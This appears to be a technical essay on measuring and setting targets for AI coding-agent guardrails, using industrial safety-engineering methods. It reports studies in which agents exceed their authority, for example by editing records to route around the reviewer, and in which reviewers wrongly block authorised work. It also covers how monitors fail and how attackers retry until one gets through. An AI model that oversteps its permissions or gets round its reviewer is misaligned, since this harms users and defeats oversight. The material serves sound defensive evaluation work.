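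Those edits got through because auto mode allows changes inside the project folder, where the test kept its records of jobs, services and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for removing a stored file, it often edited the record instead, which had the same effect in the test. Of the 78 misses in the file-removal chore, 49 happened this way. The agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the reviewer.

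Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but it works less well for files that control live systems, because a change may take effect before anyone reviews it. The proportion of edits in the test, 93 in 253, partly reflects the commands missing from the test, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gap elsewhere.

Auto mode's reviewer wrongly blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-impact settings, such as a development queue, and 34.8% in high-impact ones, such as a production queue. The miss rate fell only from 88.1% in low-impact settings to 74.7% in high-impact ones. More than half of all false blocks came from service restarts, where the reviewer often stopped production restarts that the user had authorised. Agents sometimes retried a blocked command, and each retry counted as another false block, so the rate overstates how many separate requests failed.

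One likely cause of both errors is that the reviewer doesn't see tool outputs, so it may not know who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer relies on how sweeping a command looks. It allowed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of chores accounts for part of that difference.

Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different workloads. Anthropic's cases were accidental overreach in ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, where judging authorisation is hardest. This explanation is reasonable and applies equally to the false blocks, but requests like "clean up my stale branches" are common enough that the results can't be dismissed as artificial.

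The overall benefit in this setting was small. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without any guardrail and 32.8% with auto mode.

### Calls a task does not need

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that found far fewer false blocks. The test used AgentDojo, an existing set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The researchers had the agent propose calls that a task didn't need, such as paying a stranger when the user wanted to adjust the rent, and recorded whether the guardrail allowed them. They gave the most harmful calls 27 times the weight of the mildest.

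By that weighted measure, auto mode allowed about 30% of the unneeded calls. It refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls that were legitimate for the task. Four other defences, most of them research systems, allowed 8% to 13% of the unneeded calls but refused between 5% and 40% of the legitimate ones. Although auto mode refused few legitimate calls, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.0% when auto mode was on.

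The 30% isn't a miss rate in the usual sense, because it can include harmless calls, such as checking a bank balance when the task didn't require it. The set-up was also artificial, since the researchers used the system prompt to tell the agent which call to make. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is hardly a fault, because a user who asks for a payment has presumably authorised it, but it shows that the reviewer relies heavily on the user's words.

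Sharma and colleagues also repeated the test on identical inputs, and auto mode gave the same verdict about 95% to 96% of the time. An action that is allowed once may therefore be blocked on the next attempt. Running each case only once, as in AmPermBench, does not measure this variation.

### The same operation with and without permission

Auto mode's misses often involve consent, so a useful test would keep the action the same and change only the permission. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test in October in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each of its fifty scenarios presents an operation in four contexts, two where it is lawful and two where it is forbidden. For example, issuing a refund is lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. A guardrail that always blocks or always allows such refunds gets half the cases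 wrong.

The study tested eight guardrail set-ups, excluding auto mode and Auto-review, on 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. Two made no errors: the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning turned on, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies. Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 lawful operations but also 72 of the forbidden ones. It looks for harmful content, and an unauthorised refund contains no harmful wording.

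A perfect score on this set did not reliably predict performance on a harder one. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control rules, Safeguard denied 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allowed, or 23%. In one case, it refused to let an employee view an expense claim she had submitted, because it missed an indirect rule giving her access. Qwen3.5-27B denied only 10 of the allowed requests and approved one of the 448 forbidden ones.

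The study also shows that a low miss rate can come from a malfunction. The researchers asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set out each policy requirement and its evidence before deciding. In one run, no forbidden operations went through, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones did, because the software blocked every reply it couldn't parse. The software stopped 58 of the 80 forbidden operations for that reason, and the model correctly denied the other 22. Forcing the replies into a valid format raised the lawful completions to 71, and still no forbidden operations went through.

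Claude Code also fails safe by blocking an action when the reviewer's reply doesn't parse, as Anthropic's *permission modes* explains. Block counts should separate these failures from real decisions, since fixing them means repairing the output rather than adjusting the reviewer's judgement. Jing and colleagues recommend checking both the unauthorised actions a guardrail stops and the authorised ones it lets through.

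### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared outcomes in sessions with and without a reviewer, rather than scoring the reviewer's decisions. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

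Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic examined.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, which could distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 60 of them, all flagged. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions in total, the harm rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flag sessions in each mode or how many sessions it graded.

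Users also chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. A model did the grading, so some judgements about what users had asked for are probably wrong. The comparison is still valuable because it measures actual harm against a realistic alternative. It makes it plausible that auto mode is safer than ordinary manual approval, but it can't establish by how much, and it doesn't measure false blocks.

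### An error rate depends on its workload

A miss rate is an average over the hazardous actions in a test, so it depends on the mix of action types. In Anthropic's March results, the reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions and 5.7% of exfiltration attempts. Its overall miss rate would have been 15.9% on a test with nine overeager actions for every exfiltration attempt, and 6.8% with those proportions reversed.

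The average can conceal even more in the case of false blocks. Suppose that 1% of harmless actions in everyday coding are as hard to judge as those in AmPermBench, and that the reviewer wrongly blocks 31.9% of these but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-block rate is then

(0.01 × 31.9%) + (0.99 × 0.1%) = 0.42%

which is almost exactly what Anthropic measured. The 0.1% and the 1% are invented, but they show that the two results can both be right. An engineer who spends all day restarting production services would experience something closer to 32% than to 0.4%.

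The number of hazards also varies with the workload. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often they exceeded their authority. Claude Code's rate was zero when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed only that statement. A guardrail with a constant miss rate would let through more harm without the statement because there would be more hazards to miss.

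Guardrails also change after someone has measured them. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the default reviewing model in place of Sonnet 4.6, which was used for the March figures. The reviewer now also reads the project's standing instructions and, before some destructive commands, a report of any unsaved work the command might discard. The definition of a hazard has changed too. The March policy blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch, but the November policy normally allows it. Outside researchers also vary the setup. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for example, ran auto mode with gpt-5.6-luna as the reviewing model.

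Anthropic's 17% comes from Sonnet 4.6 applying the March policy to 52 actions from the company's own sessions. Another team can't compare that number with its limit until it measures the current reviewer on the kinds of actions its own agents propose.

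## Setting both targets for an agent guardrail and testing whether they are met

A team can set a miss-rate limit for its own agents with the same arithmetic that gave the tank's trip a required PFDavg:

largest acceptable miss rate = tolerable harmful actions per year ÷ (hazardous proposals per year × failure probabilities of the other layers)

The limit on false blocks comes from a separate calculation based on the time they waste. Both calculations are easy, but finding the inputs is harder. Showing that a reviewer meets the miss-rate limit is also harder, because real hazards are rare.

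### A miss-rate limit for each kind of harm

The team first groups the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a precedent in aviation certification, which grades failures from minor to catastrophic and sets a lower target probability for each more severe grade.

The example below uses invented figures. A team runs 50 agent sessions a day, 250 days a year, and the reviewer checks 200 tool calls per session, or 10,000 calls a day. If 1 call in 10,000 is hazardous, the agent proposes 250 hazardous actions a year.

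| Group of actions | Hazardous proposals per year | Share the other layers fail to stop | Tolerable harmful actions per year | Largest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local and easy to undo, such as deleting a local branch | 200 | 100% | 40 | 20% |
| Shared but recoverable, such as overwriting shared history | 40 | 50% | 2 | 10% |
| Irreversible, such as destroying production data | 10 | 10% | 0.01 | 1% |

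In the last row, the limit is 0.01 ÷ (10 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%. A tolerable frequency of 0.01 a year means one such loss in 100 years for this team, or one a year across 100 similar teams.

A single limit for all actions could hide a high miss rate for the irreversible actions in the last row. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the hazards in the first two groups and half of the irreversible ones. Its overall miss rate is only 29 ÷ 250 = 11.6%, but it lets through five irreversible actions a year. The other layers stop nine in ten of those, leaving 0.5 a year, which is 50 times the limit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single tool call. When an agent pays an invoice, text from a webpage or email can do much more harm by changing some fields than others, so the paper gives each type of field its own risk budget.

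Jahanian describes an alternative for plants that multiplies each frequency by its severity and compares the total with one tolerable figure. This is simpler, but it lets a reduction in small harms offset an excess of large ones. Separate limits seem safer for agents because their small mistakes are much more common.

The third column needs the most scepticism. According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, a protection layer should be specific to the hazard, independent of the other layers, dependable and open to audit. A database login that cannot delete tables may count as protection against data loss, but not against a leaked password. The team also needs to know how often the login stops the hazards that the reviewer misses, which may differ from how often it stops hazards in general.

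The limits apply to the whole guardrail. In Ji and colleagues' test, many file edits took a route that skips the reviewer. If 1% of irreversible hazards did the same, the guardrail would reach its 1% limit for missed hazards of that kind even if the reviewer caught all the others.

The number of hazardous proposals is hard to know because nobody sees all the misses. A team can estimate it by dividing the correct blocks in its log by the share of hazards the reviewer catches. Figures from Trębacz and colleagues allow a rough estimate for OpenAI's reviewer, which denied 7 of 10,000 actions and caught 90.3% of hazards in a synthetic test. If all seven denials were correct, the agent proposed about 8 hazardous actions outside the sandbox per 10,000 actions. If only one was correct, it proposed about 1. The estimate needs redoing whenever the agent's instructions change, because Qu and Zhang found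 that the wording of instructions affects how often the agent oversteps.

### A limit on false blocks

A false block in Claude Code usually disrupts little work. Anthropic explains that the agent receives the reason for the denial and normally finds another way to continue. The session stops for human input only after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

Suppose a false block wastes three minutes on average, including the occasional interruption, and the team will accept 90 lost minutes a day across its 50 sessions. It can tolerate 30 false blocks a day, which is 0.6 per session, or 0.3% of the roughly 10,000 harmless calls. A reviewer with the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured would cause 40 a day and exceed the limit.

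Users may care more about how many sessions run without a false block. At a 0.4% false-block rate, a session with 200 reviewed calls has 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 expected false blocks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 55%

Keeping that share to 10% of sessions would require a false-block rate of about 0.05%, one-eighth of Anthropic's figure.

Assuming that false alarms on different calls are independent is convenient but probably wrong. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the range that holds without this assumption. The share of sessions with a false alarm is at least the rate per call and at most that rate multiplied by the number of calls per session, here between 0.4% and 80%. At the lower extreme, the reviewer blocks every call in a few sessions and none in the others. Both extremes average 0.8 false blocks per session, so a team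 needs to count the affected sessions directly.

Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode gave the same verdict on identical inputs at least 95% of the time, so an agent that repeated a wrongly blocked command would be denied three times in a row about 90% of the time. If errors were independent, three consecutive false blocks would occur in only about one session in 80,000.

### Why most blocks are false when hazards are rare

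A reviewer that meets its false-block limit may still be wrong almost every time it blocks a call. The table applies Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate and 17% miss rate to 10,000 reviewed calls.

| Hazardous share of calls | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

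The percentages are only illustrative, because the hazardous shares are assumptions and the two error rates come from different datasets, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. With one hazard in 10,000 calls, catching every hazard would raise the share of correct blocks only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000.

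A reviewer may therefore be set correctly even if 98% of the blocks in its log are false. Forty retries may be acceptable to prevent one deletion of production data, but not to save a local branch. The right threshold for blocking also depends on how much harm false blocks and missed hazards do.

### Risk reduction factors and the lowest integrity level

A miss rate converts to a risk reduction factor in the same way as a PFDavg, by dividing 1 by it.

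| Test | Miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests in AmPermBench (reviewer only) | 70.3% | 1.4 |
| Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 5.9 |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands also shown to human testers | 11% | 9.1 |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, begins at a risk reduction factor of 10. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* notes that there is no SIL 0, so a function that fails on more than one demand in ten has no level. Most of these results are below a factor of 10, and the Codex result is barely above it. The 52 real actions are too few to show whether Claude Code met that threshold, because the confidence interval of 8% to 30% corresponds to factors from about 12 down to 3.

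In the worked example, the three groups need factors of 5, 10 and 100. If the published rates applied to this team's work, a 17% miss rate would be low enough for local, reversible actions, and a 9.7% rate would be barely low enough for shared ones. Both would be far too high for irreversible actions.

A factor above 10 still wouldn't make a reviewer SIL 1. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to final element, and a reviewer is only the part that decides. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* also describes the numerical bands as measures for random hardware failures. ABB's *SIL Methodology* adds that, besides calculating a probability, engineers must satisfy rules about the system's architecture and show that its developers took suitable care to avoid design faults.

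### Whether a reviewer has a failure probability

The main objection to this procedure is that the reviewer has no fixed failure probability to measure, because its errors are design faults rather than hardware faults. A valve wears out at a roughly predictable rate, but a model misjudges an action because of what the input contains. The same input will probably mislead it again, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

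IEC 61508 partly supports the objection. A passage quoted in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, says that systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted". Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that the standard deliberately attaches no probability to them. It uses a qualitative grade called *systematic capability*, which depends on the techniques developers used. Software needs at least grade 3 to serve a SIL 3 function. Ladkin thinks the idea is roughly right but distrusts how the standard applies it, which is to check whether developers used a technique but not how or why they used it.

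The usual reply appears in another post on the list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. A program fails whenever certain circumstances recur, but nobody knows when they will recur, so its failures in use are still a random process. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, put this into mathematical form. Adapted to a reviewer, it becomes

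miss rate = Σ P(x) × m(x)

where the sum covers every hazardous situation x, P(x) is the probability that the next hazard is x, and m(x) is the chance that the reviewer allows it. For a deterministic program, m(x) is always 0 or 1. For a language model, it can be in between. The design faults are in m and the randomness is mostly in P, so a miss rate exists for any stated mix of situations and changes when the mix does.

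Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones, not just a similar one. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. If one combination of inputs switches that mode on, and that combination never appeared in the operating history, a long record without failures doesn't show what will happen when it does appear.

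Gao's study shows that a modest change in inputs can push a monitor's false-alarm rate above its calibrated limit. Gao tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations and raise an alarm when they detect signs of an unsafe action. Gao set one monitor's threshold using 100 safe cases so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of similar cases would cause a false alarm. Of 75 new cases from the same benchmark, 14 (18.7%) caused one. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate this high less than 0.2% of the time.

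Attackers create a harder problem because they choose x where m(x) is high. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who could submit many versions of an attack and succeeded if any version got through. With one set of instructions, the guardrail missed 33% of attacks in the ordinary test but 80% when attackers had 100 tries. With another set, it missed no more than 7% even after 100 tries. Some guardrails therefore withstand this kind of attack much better than others, but neither result covers attackers who use a different method.

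The objection rules out any claim to a universal failure probability and makes a measured miss rate a poor basis for security against attackers. Stopping attackers requires layers that don't depend on judgement, such as a blocked network connection or a login without the dangerous permission. A rate measured on a team's own workload is still useful for accidental overreach. It can show which of two reviewers performs better on the same cases, whether an update made things worse, and which groups of actions need another layer. Ladkin and Littlewood go further for conventional software, arguing that it inherits a numerical reliability requirement from the safety function it serves. They think developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets this requirement, although the standard doesn't make them.

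### How many seeded hazards a test needs

The team in the example can test its reviewer by *seeding* hazards, the counterpart of a plant's proof test. A tester places a hazardous tool call in a realistic session, with execution switched off, and records whether the guardrail blocks it. The team can't wait for real hazards instead, because its agents propose only about ten irreversible ones a year, and any that the reviewer missed might go unnoticed.

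If the true miss rate is α, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − α)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below α, that chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − α)

For a 1% limit, this gives 298.1, so the reviewer must block 299 seeded hazards in a row. Gao uses the same formula for false-alarm limits. Ladkin and Littlewood give similar figures for safety software, about 300 demands without failure for a 1% limit and 3,000 for 0.1%. The three limits in the example need the following tests.

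| Miss-rate limit | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed if one miss occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to choose between the two columns before testing starts. A reviewer can meet the limit and still fail the test. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of blocking all 299. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

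Repeated attempts create the opposite problem: a version that doesn't meet the limit can pass by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the reviewer's instructions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1%, and tests each on a fresh set of 299 hazards. Although none is below the 1% limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one version catches all 299 hazards and passes. Jawad and colleagues avoid this by dividing the permitted chance of a false pass (5% here, 10% in their case) by the number of versions. With 20 versions and a 1% limit, each version then needs 597 trials without a miss.

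The trials must also be independent, which is difficult to arrange with generated test cases. Thirty scenarios with ten rewordings each appear to make 300 trials. But if the reviewer treats all the rewordings of a scenario alike, there are only 30, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent task templates for setting a threshold. A 10% limit needs at least 29, so the procedure did not set a threshold. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that successive actions in a single session aren't independent either, because each depends on what came before.

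A larger sample doesn't make up for hazards that the test leaves out, just as testing a valve more often doesn't reveal an internal leak if the test doesn't check for one. Seeding 299 force-pushes doesn't measure whether the guardrail catches leaked passwords. A team can draw its seeds from its own incident log and past misses, then add cases from any severity group missing from the log.

As in Jing and colleagues' test, each seeded hazard should be paired with a harmless case that uses the same command in circumstances that make it acceptable. Otherwise, a reviewer that blocks everything gets a perfect score. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) built 15 such pairs for industrial machines. In one pair, the command sets a machine's speed while a protective light beam is either clear or interrupted. Given only the command, one model allowed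 everything and another denied everything, so neither got both cases right in any pair.

Finally, measuring a miss rate requires knowing which actions are hazardous. Ladkin and Littlewood's method assumes that testers detect every failure. That may be realistic for a file that contains a password, but not for ambiguous consent. The person who checked a sample of AmPermBench's automated labels disagreed with 12% of the sample, which is too much disagreement to verify a 1% miss rate.

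### Logging blocks and repeating the tests

The false-block limit is much easier to check, because every false block leaves a record. The example team would see about 41 blocks a day, few enough for someone to judge whether each was correct. Over a five-day week with 50,000 reviewed calls, a reviewer with a 0.4% false-block rate would cause about 200 false blocks, while the limit allows 150. If the errors are roughly independent, this difference is enough to show that the reviewer exceeds the limit.

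A useful log entry includes the proposed action, the user's relevant messages, the layer that blocked the action, the reason given, the versions of the model, instructions and policy, and what happened next. Trębacz and colleagues monitor user overrides, frequently flagged commands, approval rates and delays. An override is only weak evidence of a false block, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The person judging the entry should therefore compare the action with what the user had authorised. Repeated attempts at one blocked command should share an incident number, so the team can count both the blocks and the separate problems behind them.

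A log of blocks contains no misses. The team could also audit the calls the reviewer allowed, but if one call in 10,000 is hazardous and the reviewer misses 17% of hazards, the team would have to read about 59,000 allowed calls to find one missed hazard. Audits are therefore better for finding new kinds of hazard to seed than for estimating the miss rate.

Guardrail test results go out of date when the system or its work changes, rather than with time as proof test results do. Bensalem and colleagues write that if a developer replaces the underlying model, the safety probabilities have to be estimated again from new runs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes an equally strict rule for conventional software, under which operating hours count as evidence only if the software stays exactly the same throughout. A new reviewing model, a reworded instruction,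 a changed policy or a new kind of work for the agent should therefore trigger both the seeded tests and a fresh count of false blocks.

### Published attempts at numerical targets

In their accounts of their reviewers, Anthropic and OpenAI report measured error rates but state no maximum rate for false blocks or missed hazards. Researchers have proposed several ways to set one.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates a control's effectiveness as the probability of catastrophe without it divided by the probability with it, in effect a risk reduction factor. For a simulated warehouse robot the factor was 1.5. The inputs are assumed values that nobody has calibrated against real losses, so the results can rank designs but can't show that a design meets a target.

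*CORA* (2026) lets the user of a phone-operating agent set a budget for harmful actions, such as 1%, and sets the blocking threshold to keep the expected rate within it. The budget is a share of all proposed actions, so if only 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, an agent with no guardrail already meets a 1% budget. A limit on the miss rate avoids this problem because it counts only hazardous actions.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) presents a method that can guarantee a limit on missed detections or on false alarms, and reports that a low limit on misses brings many false alarms. A low limit on false alarms can also bring many misses. When Gao set a monitor's threshold for at most 5% false alarms, the monitor raised no false alarms on the test cases but caught only 2 of the 38 cases with an unsafe action.

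Jawad and colleagues come closest to setting priorities as process engineers do. Their method searches for instructions for the judge that keep the miss rate below a chosen limit with 90% confidence, then picks the version that passes the most harmless inputs. In one test, the judge was gpt-5.4-mini and the attacks were instructions hidden in ordinary documents. At a 10% limit, the selected version missed 1% of attacks and wrongly blocked 22% of harmless inputs. At a 30% limit, it missed 18% and wrongly blocked 11%.

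These guardrails screen text rather than tool calls, so their false-block rates aren't directly comparable with those of coding agents. At a rate of 11%, a session with 200 reviewed calls would still have about 22 false blocks, far above the example team's limit of 0.6. The method minimizes false blocks but sets no maximum for them, and Jawad and colleagues list controlling false blocks and missed hazards at once as an open problem.

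## Choosing the threshold for blocking

After setting limits for both errors, as in the worked example above, a team still has to decide how suspicious an action must look before the guardrail blocks it. Some guardrails give each proposed action a risk score and block it if the score reaches a *threshold*. A reviewer that returns only a verdict also has a threshold, but it depends on the wording of the reviewer's instructions, such as Anthropic's "err on the side of blocking", and the team can't move it by a known amount.

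### Twelve scored actions

The scores below are invented.

| Actions | Risk scores |
|---|---|
| Eight harmless | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 |
| Four hazardous | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 |

The scores of harmless actions and hazards overlap, so no threshold separates them. The harmless action that scored 0.80 might be a force-push that the user requested in words the reviewer misread, and the hazard that scored 0.10 might be an ordinary-looking script that deletes shared logs.

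| Threshold | False blocks | Missed hazards | Total cost if a miss costs the same as a false block | Total cost if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.35 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.09 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down in the threshold catches one more hazard. The first two steps each add one false block, and the last adds two. That last step isn't worth taking if a missed hazard and a false block are equally bad, but it clearly is if a miss is ten times worse.

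### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is hazardous. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, because it does harm only if it is hazardous. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false block. Blocking is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_false block ≤ p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_false block ÷ (C_false block + C_miss)

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for code review and describes it as the standard Bayes decision rule for a choice between two actions. If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, which selects the last row of the table.

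For agents the ratio may be much larger. In the earlier example a false block wasted three minutes, so a hazard that takes 50 hours to repair wastes 1,000 times as much time. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001. On average, 1,000 of every 1,001 blocks at that threshold are false, and together they waste the same 50 hours that the one correct block saves.

That sounds as if almost anything would be blocked, but hazards are also rare. If 1 action in 10,000 is hazardous, a typical action has a risk of 0.0001, ten times below the threshold. The evidence about a particular action has to make up the difference. Bayes' rule gives the calculation in odds:

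odds of hazard after the evidence = odds before × how many times more common the evidence is among hazardous actions than among harmless ones

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*. The odds of a hazard start at 1 to 9,999 and have to reach 1 to 1,000, so the likelihood ratio must be about 10. If 30% of hazardous actions delete something the user never mentioned, and 1% of harmless actions do, the ratio is 30. Such a deletion raises the risk to about 0.003, so the guardrail should block it. If a "force" option appears in 20% of hazardous actions and 4% of harmless ones, the ratio is only 5. The risk is then 0.0005, so the guardrail should allow the action if there is no other evidence of a hazard.

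| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false block | Threshold | Evidence needed at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10,000 to 1 for hazard before blocking |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1,000 to 1 for hazard before blocking |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 to 1 for hazard before blocking |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | About even |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 to 1 for harmless before allowing |

In the last row the rule blocks nearly everything, because it allows an action only when there is very strong evidence that the action is harmless, and few reviewers will have such evidence. At three minutes per false block, a ratio of a million equates one missed hazard with 50,000 hours of work, which is a plausible estimate of the harm from destroying a company's production data. Tuning a reviewer's threshold is probably the wrong way to handle actions that could do this much damage. A fixed prohibition, such as a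 login that cannot delete the database, blocks them more reliably, and a person can approve the rare deletion that someone wants. The reviewer can then use a more moderate threshold for everything else.

Asking a person also has a downside, and *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) includes it in the calculation. The paper covers screening the documents that an AI system retrieves, some of which an attacker may have planted, and it assigns separate losses to a miss, a false block and a referral. If the person always decides correctly, referral has the lowest expected loss when p is above C_referral ÷ C_miss and below 1 − C_referral ÷ C_false block. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks and a question is half as bad as one false block, the guardrail should ask whenever p is between 0.0005 and 0.5. That range would produce many questions, and people who get many questions don't always decide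 correctly. The paper's main experiments don't use this three-way rule (allow, block or ask), so they don't show how well it would work.

### Why OpenAI made its code reviewer less sensitive

The same arithmetic can favour a high threshold. OpenAI has a model, separate from Auto-review, that comments on proposed code changes. For this model, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) put *precision*, the share of comments that are correct, ahead of recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, they explain that they accepted a modest loss of recall because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy.

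They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Setting this to zero and solving for the probability that the comment is correct gives a threshold of

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

This is the cost rule with an extra term for the time a developer spends checking every comment, including the correct ones. If a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should comment when the comment is at least 15/70, or 21%, likely to be correct. If catching the bug would save 100 hours, the threshold drops to 0.25%. The preference for precision therefore depends on ordinary bugs wasting relatively little time, and it wouldn't hold for a bug that destroys data.

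Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is a rough indication of its precision. Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible, instead of precision, in the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training its coding models, because oversensitive checks are acceptable during training. They warn that a single verifier used for both jobs could fail at both.

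A test or a colleague may still catch a bug that a code reviewer overlooks, but a deletion that an agent guardrail misses takes effect at once. The argument about noisy tools still applies to guardrails, and it is a reason to count lost trust as part of the harm from a false block.

### When the score isn't a probability

The cost rule assumes that p is *calibrated*, meaning that about one in 1,000 of the actions with a score of 0.001 is hazardous. Checking this is laborious because a sample of 3,000 actions with that score would contain only about three hazards, and would have a 5% chance of containing none.

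Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that return a probability for each of several options. The usual fix for poor calibration adjusts all of a model's scores with a single number. Brom reports that after this fix, calibration still failed in the tail, where the threshold falls when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A model can therefore look well calibrated on average but give unreliable probabilities near the threshold.

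A score also depends on the base rate of hazards in the set used to calibrate the reviewer. If half the actions in that set are hazardous, a score of 0.9 means the evidence is nine times as likely for a hazardous action as for a safe one. If only one in 10,000 real actions is hazardous, the same evidence gives a risk of about 0.0009. When a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is a risk of about 0.001, so the guardrail should let that action run.

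### Telling the reviewer what errors cost

The reviewing model's instructions can state how harmful false blocks and missed hazards are, leaving the model to weigh them. Kudum and colleagues tested this approach on proposed code changes, called patches. For each of 360 issues from Python projects, they chose one patch that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed. Four reviewing models estimated each patch's probability of failure and decided whether to accept it, giving 15,792 responses across all the experiments.

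In the main comparison, each model assessed the same patch with the same evidence under two prompts. One prompt weighted accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one equally. The other weighted accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily and included the resulting threshold of 0.091. Between the two prompts, the reported probability of failure moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. It should have stayed the same, because the weights affect only the decision, not how likely the patch is to fail.

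Some of that movement is noise, since the models also gave different answers when asked the same question twice. The movement was larger than the noise for three of the four models, but not clearly so for DeepSeek. In a controlled subset, three of the models reported lower risk on average under the high penalty, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the movement. Mistral often gave the threshold itself as its estimate. It did this in 37 of 80 cases in one set, and never in the matching cases where the prompt didn't print that number.

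The decisions were poor. The table shows the loss per pair of patches, one good and one bad, counting 10 for accepting the bad patch and 1 for rejecting the good one. Rejecting every patch would give a loss of 1 per pair.

| Reviewer | The model's own decision | Code applies the threshold to the risk stated under 10:1 costs | Code applies the threshold to the risk stated under equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
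| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
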